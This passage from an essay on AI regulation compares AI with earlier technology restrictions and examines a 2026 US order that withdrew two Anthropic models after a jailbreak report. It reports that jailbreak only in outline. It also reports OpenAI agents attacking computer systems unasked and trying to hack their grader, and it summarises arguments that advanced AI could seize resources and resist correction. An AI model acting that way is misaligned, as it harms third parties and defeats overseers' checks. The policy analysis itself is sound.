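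The treaty also required governments to review the controls at least every four years, with advice from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. If the parties can't reach a consensus, they can tighten the timetable for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds countries that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Unlike a sunset clause, this procedure leaves the existing limits in force if governments can't agree.

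Governments could apply for an exemption to keep using a chemical if no feasible alternative existed and the chemical was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society. American companies sold CFC asthma inhalers until 2013 under such exemptions. Exemptions can also protect people who just prefer the old product. Industrial countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, but some American strawberry growers kept using it until 2016.

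The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion, and rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, including some that had objected to giving up cheap refrigeration to solve a problem that rich countries had mostly caused.

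Regular review of the Montreal Protocol helped governments correct a mistake. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs as well. Monitoring also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

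The protocol was still late. CFCs last decades in the atmosphere, and a United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would not return to its 1980 state until around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The protocol also had advantages that rules for other technologies may lack. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, could expect to profit from the substitutes. Inspectors could count tonnes of a known chemical, and scientists could check the totals by sampling the air.

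## How far AI resembles the earlier cases

Governments had proposals for limiting CFCs ready when the ozone hole became news. The US government had much less ready in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their release. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but the officials who gave that order were responding to a security report rather than to voters.

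### Wide concern that seldom decides votes

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The concern crosses party lines, with 71 per cent of Democrats, 59 per cent of independents and 66 per cent of Republicans in a YouGov (2026) poll saying they thought AI was advancing too quickly.

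This worry about speed isn't new. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63 per cent in February. But Gallup (2026) found that Americans' general attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, and that they had worsened most among young adults.

These polls don't show that AI decides many votes. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party would handle it better. Germans who opposed nuclear power could vote for the Greens, as many did in Baden-Württemberg after Fukushima, but Americans who want to slow AI have no obvious party to vote for. In 2023, fewer than one American in 200 named AI as the country's most important issue. That alone doesn't prove the concern is shallow, since just as few named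 Medicare or Social Security.

Data centres, warehouses of computers that run AI, have had more influence on elections because they affect particular towns and household bills. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 per cent of people would support a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 per cent if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent at $50. This opposition could fade if companies paid for their own power, even if the models became more dangerous.

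Some local governments have already refused data centres. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year, and the city council in Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large project. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, estimated that by March 2025 local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion. But Tucson's developer pressed on with a site outside the city limits. A local ban may only move a data centre, and a town council has no control over the AI systems that companies train elsewhere.

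A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 goes much further. Public Citizen and other non-profit groups want to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Asbestos victims sued over diseases that doctors had already diagnosed, and it will probably be harder to persuade a judge to stop a technology because of harm it might cause.

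### What AI shares with the earlier technologies

AI differs most from GM crops in what it offers its users. European shoppers gained almost nothing from GM soya, whereas people choose to use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that more Americans are using them even though views of AI tilt negative. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use was rising while opinions were worsening, and that 7 in 10 people expected AI to cut jobs. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients because they feared losing customers, but AI companies have less to fear from critics who keep using their products.

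This protects existing models better than future ones. A halt on new models would let people keep the ones they already use, much as the EU's halt left approved GM crops on the market. Most people don't know what they would gain from a model that doesn't exist yet, so they might accept such a halt much more readily than a ban on the chatbot they use at work.

| Feature | AI in late 2026 | Closest earlier case | Main difference |
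|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Hospitals, companies and researchers rely on a few firms' models | German reactors in 2011 | Users can often switch models quickly |
| Substitution | Older or rival models can replace a withdrawn one | British MMR vaccine brands in 1992 | Nothing similar would replace all advanced models at once |
| Latency | Cyberattacks could follow a release within days, while effects on jobs may take years | RotaShield for fast harms, asbestos for slow ones | The same model could cause both |
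| Benefit to users | Direct and easy to see | Electricity from reactors | Users can't yet see what future models would offer |
| Number of producers | A few companies lead | CFC manufacturers | Anyone with enough computers can run a published model |
| International rivalry | The United States and China compete for the lead | Nuclear weapons | Private companies build the leading models |

AI is easier to regulate because it has few producers. AI Impacts points out that training a leading model takes a lot of expensive hardware, and that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. A regulator could therefore control much of AI development by overseeing those companies.

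Rivalry with China makes restraint harder. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but Trump has resisted for fear of helping China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies win customers abroad. The countries that gave up GM crops or reactors faced no comparable rivalry. But fear of foreign rivals can also lead a government to restrict its own companies, as it did in June 2026.

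### Served models and published weights

Anthropic's models run in data centres and customers use them over the internet, so the company can withdraw a model within hours and restore it almost as fast. None of the earlier technologies was as easy to withdraw and restore. Asbestos stayed in buildings after the bans, and German engineers had begun dismantling reactors before public opinion changed.

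Other developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run a copy. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain a model's distribution after that. A government could still forbid companies to sell access to the model or stop the developer from publishing the next one, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

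Encryption software is a useful precedent. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for scrambling messages, when US law treated exports of strong encryption much like exports of weapons. PGP soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case, and the government largely lifted the export controls in 2000.

The difference between served models and published weights matters most for harms that take time to discover. If users find a dangerous ability a year after release, the maker can still fix or withdraw a served model. With published weights, the last good opportunity to act is before publication, when the evidence is weakest. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore much more severe for published models.

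### How the US government switched off two models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend against such attacks.

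Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that the company refused.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

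The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks described it as a route to a working "cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had not specified the danger and that the technique exposed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models.

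Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

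On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models, to share information about jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government research.

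### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein writes that the department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

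Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions cited in the letter. One concerns exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country, allies included. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

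Neither provision settles whether a foreigner who uses a chatbot has received an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as a release.

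The government's best reply is that access can eventually reveal a model's abilities. A foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But with effort, engineers can also work out a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

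Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" before the letter became public, partly because a model's answers might be controlled information if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. The published letter weakened that argument because it restricted entire models rather than particular answers. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

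### Hospitals abroad and calls for European AI

Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed online, or to competitors' models. Even so, the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The order's effect on these users was the hardest part to defend, because the US government had not accused them of anything and they had no say in its decision. Poor countries likewise had no say in the withdrawal of the RotaShield vaccine.

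European politicians took the shutdown as a warning about depending on American technology. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it. Nine days before the shutdown, the European Commission had already proposed Europe's main policy response, a package to build up the EU's own chips, cloud computing and AI. The shutdown gave the package's supporters a vivid example of the risk. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that unilateral control might briefly increase American leverage but encourage allies to become less dependent on American AI.

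### Judging the June order by the five tests

The June order was abrupt, but not late in the usual sense, because people had been using these particular models for only three days. It also reversed the approach of the administration, which had chosen a voluntary system ten days earlier.

*Net harm prevented* was probably small. Nobody has shown that the order stopped an attack, and Anthropic's tests suggest that attackers had other models to use. Users lost the models for almost three weeks, and programmers now get more false alarms. Supporters of the order can fairly say that it pushed Anthropic to fix a weakness it had refused to treat as urgent, but the government didn't need to cut off every foreigner to get a better filter.

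The order's *fit with the evidence* was poor, although a credible warning about cyberattacks can justify a brief pause before anyone knows how serious the problem is. The officials who suspended RotaShield could compare the reports with a known background rate. The equivalent in June would have been to check what other models could already do, but the government never published such a comparison. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said another part of the department was responsible for such assessments. Excluding foreigners was also a poor fit for the risk of a jailbreak, because American criminals could use it just as well.

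The controls had almost no *durability*, lasting eighteen days, but the government's new role in releases has lasted longer. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to partners approved by the administration. Officials reportedly completed the "voluntary" review framework in August but kept it secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) called it voluntary "in name only", and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate.

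The order did best on the *ability to correct a mistake*. The government eased it in stages, and Anthropic needed only a day to bring Fable back, while Japan took almost nine years to restore its HPV recommendation. But the quick recovery owed more to the technology than to the order, which had no expiry date and no published test for when it would end. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have let both sides argue about how serious a jailbreak was instead of about each other's motives.

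The order did worst on *legitimacy*. The government sent a private letter to one company, without a hearing or, as Kessler confirmed, a review by other departments. The closure of Germany's Biblis reactors was unlawful partly because it lacked a proper hearing. The order also looked like punishment, whether or not it was, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

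A government may have reason to act fast and in private, because publishing the details of a jailbreak can help attackers and a hearing takes time. But it can keep a technique secret and still explain which law it is using, what the company must fix and when the restriction will end. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to end its dispute with a government that could switch off its products.

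### Writers who reason from the earlier cases

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that with technologies as broadly useful as AI, "proliferation is the default". He noted that the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and that Japan shut itself off from most of the world for centuries, but that both eventually adopted the technologies they had resisted.

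Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replied that a delay can be useful even if the technology eventually spreads. The Ottoman and Japanese delays lasted far longer than the few years AI campaigners often ask for. Harrison also argued that electricity and printing are poor comparisons because individual inventors developed them, while a few rich companies build frontier models. Suleyman's claim fits published weights well, but Harrison's argument fits the few served models that remain under their makers' control. The events of June show how quickly a government can reach those makers.

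Harrison then tried to estimate how much protest had contributed to past restrictions. For each case, he gave a range for the probability of the restriction with protests minus its probability without them.

| Restriction | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| EU halt on GM approvals, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| German nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
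| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 |

An effect of 30 to 50 points means that if the GM halt had an 80 per cent chance with protests, it would have had a 30 to 50 per cent chance without them. Harrison calls these ranges confidence intervals, but they are personal judgements, not statistical results. He says he spent only two to five hours on most of the cases. For GM crops, he spent more than 70 hours and surveyed six historians, so that estimate deserves more weight. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests.

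The short research time shows in places. Harrison lists Italy among countries that never introduced nuclear power, although it had working reactors until after its 1987 referendum. The German estimate is also hard to interpret because it depends on which protests you assume never happened. Merkel might still have closed the oldest reactors after Fukushima without the demonstrations of March 2011, but if there had been no anti-nuclear campaigning in the previous four decades, there might have been no Green party to fear and no phase-out law to return to.

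Harrison's list has the same selection problem as other collections of restrained technologies, so it can't show how often protest fails. His claim that geopolitical incentives aren't overriding also has weak support. Swedish leaders gave up nuclear weapons partly because they doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, so their strategic incentive to continue was modest. American officials see a much larger strategic benefit in AI.

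Some also worry that stopping AI would require a worldwide police state or leave humanity to stagnate. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts answered that regulation has often stalled one industry while the rest of society carried on. Regulation made new nuclear plants too expensive in the United States, which built almost none for 45 years after 1978, while other industries kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that this halt was coming might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. Heninger also argues that stopping innovation is easier than stopping the spread of something that already exists, because advanced research tends to cluster in a few places and other countries can't easily rebuild a cluster that has broken up.

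This is a good answer to predictions of a police state, but a country can carry on and still suffer serious harm. Germany carried on after closing its reactors, but extra pollution from coal killed several hundred people a year. Heninger also acknowledges that his examples cover pauses of about 50 years at most. And AI may be harder to separate from other industries than nuclear power was, because companies already use it in their own research and programming. The longer that continues, the less a halt in AI would resemble losing a single industry.

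The choice of comparison can also determine which policies seem possible. RAND, an American research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), and distinguished physical assets from software and knowledge. Inspectors can count uranium and could also count the specialised chips that train large models, but they can't count copies of a file. The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful before a developer trains a model, and the encryption comparison after someone has published it.

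## The dispute over when to regulate AI

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, so in June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Companies, scholars and campaigners disagree about when to pass such a law. Anthropic has asked for narrow rules before an accident happens, while some legal scholars would wait for more evidence. The campaign group PauseAI wants development to stop now. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, doubt that governments will agree on much until there is a crisis, and want them to prepare for one.

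### Act early and narrowly

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing disasters. It pointed to how quickly models were improving. In October 2023 an Anthropic model could solve about 2 per cent of a set of real programming problems, and a year later a newer one could solve 49 per cent.

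Anthropic wanted the law to build on its own safety policy, which requires stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Companies would have to publish such policies and their test results, and regulators would give them incentives to make the policies effective. Anthropic also wanted simple rules, because it feared that pointless paperwork would turn people against all safety regulation. It preferred a federal law but accepted state laws as a backstop.

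The eighteen months ended in April 2026. By then Congress had passed nothing, but California had passed SB 53 and New York had passed the RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws cover most of what Anthropic had asked for on transparency, but they don't say how good a safety plan must be. The June withdrawal order came about six weeks after the deadline and fits the warning about rushed decisions fairly well. But a transparency law would not have prevented it, since the dispute was over how dangerous a known weakness was.

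The Montreal Protocol began with modest limits, but its review procedure let governments tighten them within three years. Britain's 1931 asbestos regulations had no such procedure and stayed narrow for decades. A narrow first law on AI therefore needs an easy way to extend it, or companies may treat it as the most they can be asked to do.

### From transparency to a speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had changed its position on regulation by June 2026. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. Transparency laws would provide evidence in the meantime. Then Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Amodei now wanted regulation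 like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

Under Amodei's proposal, outside experts would test models above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered his essay on 10 June. Two days later the government shut off Anthropic's models, with few of the safeguards he had asked for.

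In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI was speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a large group of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including some at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

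By the end of November, Amodei had outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed risk assessments, mandatory testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the pace of development. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training and internal use, not just public release, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January.

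Amodei has followed the evidence more closely in changing his position than most governments did in the earlier cases. His changes also show how quickly a narrow law can become inadequate. New York's law had not yet taken effect when one of its supporters decided that transparency was no longer enough.

### The leaked bill and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's lobbying in Washington was more cautious than its chief executive's essays. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come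 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay the evaluators who tested their models, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

Many safety advocates were furious about the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and said it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. He also feared that a weak law would stop Congress from passing a stronger one later, much as the 1931 asbestos rules took pressure off the British government. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not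 Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Within days the company promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, attacked the bill from the other side. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold he predicted would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

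The two complaints are compatible, because a bill can burden small companies with testing costs, as Europe's GM rules did, and also protect large ones from a government order. Anthropic also has a great deal to gain. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on how fast the whole industry advances might help Anthropic keep its lead.

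But a commercial interest doesn't make a proposal wrong. DuPont expected to profit from replacements for CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol was still one of the best rules in the historical record. The treaty was safer from capture because governments negotiated it and independent scientists could measure the result. Amodei himself writes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. His November proposals would cost Anthropic more than the October draft would, so the next text the company sends to Congress will be better evidence of its intentions than either essay.

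### Wait for evidence

The law professor Gregory Dickinson and his co-author Kevin Frazier think legislators are far more likely to act too early than too late. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), they argue that statutes are "sticky" because companies reorganise around a new law and the people who handle compliance gain an interest in keeping it. A big state can also set the rules for everyone else. California's fire-safety standard for furniture led manufacturers across the country to add flame retardants that may be toxic, and the state did not revise the standard until 2013, almost forty years after adopting it.

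They also argue that technical definitions become outdated. Several AI laws and bills identify dangerous models by how much computing power developers used to train them. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a company that can now afford a tenth of the legal threshold will be able to afford all of it in under seven years, whether or not its models are dangerous. A law that at first covered only a few giants would gradually cover ordinary companies too. A minimum revenue requirement, like the $500 million in California's law, reduces this problem.

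If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want them to write laws that expire unless renewed. They also propose a "sunrise clause", which delays a rule until the agency has the staff and tests to enforce it, and a compulsory review of whether the rule reduced harm. They doubt that politicians will do any of this, because voters reward visible action. So they would rely mostly on the common law, which judges develop case by case. They argue that courts already know how to handle negligence and defective products, and that lawsuits uncover hidden facts.

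Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also prefers product liability to government approval. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, shares the worry about premature statutes, but he has proposed that private bodies licensed by the government certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Ball opposed California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but viewed SB 53 more favorably because it was more restrained.

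Europe's experience with gene editing supports the claim that statutes are slow to change, since a definition from 2001 will still govern new techniques until 2028. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that legislators usually err by acting too soon, because no collection of regulatory mistakes yet provides an error rate.

Asbestos is a fair test of relying on the courts. American lawsuits drove buyers away even without a federal ban, but mass claims began years after most experts had accepted the danger, and much of the money never reached the victims. Liability can make a company more careful if it expects to be able to pay for the harm it causes, but it is a poor deterrent to a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company.

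In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology regulation, answer the argument for waiting. They compare waiting to letting factories pollute and cleaning up later, and point out that a decision not to act also shapes society. They accept that early rules often aim at the wrong danger. When steam trains were new, officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and paid too little attention to exploding boilers. But they reject the idea that a government has only one chance to regulate, since it can change its rules as it learns.

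This is right in principle, but the two authors admit that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability. The EU's AI Act also shows that a government can revise a law quickly without having learned much. In late 2025, before all of the act had taken effect, the European Commission announced plans to change it, and the authors report that the Trump administration had pressed for looser rules. A law is more likely to improve if it specifies in advance what evidence should lead to a change.

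### Stop or pause now

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of more powerful general AI systems. The halt would last until developers could show that such systems were safe and the public had democratic control over them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most detailed argument for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well in training, rather than writing its goals in code, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers how it will behave in very different conditions. They argue that a system far more capable than people, with goals even slightly different from ours, would have reason to seize resources and prevent anyone from correcting it. The first failure could kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from it. They therefore want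 governments to monitor any collection of more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre as a last resort.

The earlier example of early restraint shows why this argument is hard to dismiss. In that example, restraint was worthwhile if p(K − k + d) was greater than c + (1 − p)qL. If the chance of harm p is only 1 per cent but the damage d is 2,000 instead of 20, the left side is 0.01 × 2,050 = 20.5 and the right side is about 9.9. Restraint is then worthwhile even though the harm is unlikely, because the damage would be so large.

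The same formula shows the main weakness of a pause, which is that it may continue after AI is found to be safe. If the chance q of that is 50 per cent and the resulting loss L is 100, the right side rises to 53.5 and the pause is no longer worthwhile. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is partly true, an unnecessary pause could lead to many deaths, as the withdrawal of RotaShield did in poor countries. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that these figures are far too low for human extinction. Nobody can reliably measure either the probability or the loss, so the formula can't settle the dispute.

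Amodei also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for one, would have achieved little because models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. That may be true of laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to train inspectors and draft agreements, much as they did in the decade before the Montreal Protocol.

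Past moratoriums suggest that the conditions for ending a pause matter as much as those for starting one. The governments that halted GM approvals said what would end the halt, while Japan set no condition for restoring its HPV recommendation. PauseAI's condition is closer to Japan's case, because researchers don't agree on how anyone could prove that a highly capable model is safe. A treaty could reduce this problem by naming the tests a developer must pass and the body that would judge the results.

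### Counting on a warning shot

Some people who fear AI expect a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that frightens governments into acting before a larger one. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, argues against relying on this because the first disaster might be too large to recover from. She also argues that an accident persuades people only if they already understand the danger, so campaigners have to make their case beforehand.

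The earlier cases mostly support her. Germany closed reactors within days of the Fukushima accident because it had a large anti-nuclear movement, a Green party and a recent phase-out law. The accident changed little elsewhere. Opponents of GM crops won without any accident involving the crops, while decades of asbestos deaths prompted little action.

The OpenAI incident was a small warning shot with mixed effects. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and he reports that the White House later announced an accord recommending evaluators inside AI companies. But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act in September. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged agreement on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that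 the fears were "becoming a panic". The incident increased worry among people already worried about AI, but others mostly kept their views.

### Prepare for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, also see AI governance as stalled, but they conclude that rapid global progress may be possible only after a disaster. They think this because the United States and China are competing for the lead, smaller powers want investment, and international bodies can't enforce much. They don't welcome a disaster, and they write that crises "have not reliably produced good governance". They advise having good rules ready before one happens.

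Chatham House recommends that governments agree on draft treaties now and leave the hardest questions, such as who pays, until later. Its model is the 2016 agreement to cut HFCs, for which American negotiators had prepared a full draft years before other governments would accept it. Each draft should have separate parts, so that negotiators can use the ones that suit a particular crisis. Chatham House also recommends emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance. Officials could then demand data or temporarily restrict a system, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. Government AI safety institutes, which already test models, would become the recognised technical authorities.

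The researchers base this advice mainly on three crises, which Chatham House describes in detail. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all the major economies suffered at once and understood roughly why. Governments could respond immediately through existing central banks and finance ministries. Later reforms included a scoring system for the world's largest banks. A bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

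In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day. It disrupted over a third of the hospital trusts in England and cost the health service £92 million. Britain's new cyber security centre coordinated the response with private companies, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address that the malware checked. The attack led Britain to reorganise how it handles such emergencies but produced few international rules, because no institution had the authority to write them.

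Covid-19 did far more damage than either, with an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, but produced much weaker international rules than its scale might suggest. Countries disagreed about where the virus came from, experts became political targets, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. The researchers conclude that a crisis is most useful when it hurts all the major powers equally, has a clear cause, and is the responsibility of a body people already trust.

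Those conditions make it unwise to rely on an AI crisis to bring about good regulation. China could blame the United States for an attack carried out with an American model, and the United States could blame China for one carried out with a Chinese model. Experts already disagree about how dangerous existing models are. Three cases are also too few to show that preparation caused the better results, and the researchers accept that the success of the financial reforms is disputed. American politicians began to weaken those reforms within a few years.

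The response to Chernobyl is stronger evidence for having drafts ready. In September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted one convention on reporting nuclear accidents and another on helping countries respond to them. They could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years.

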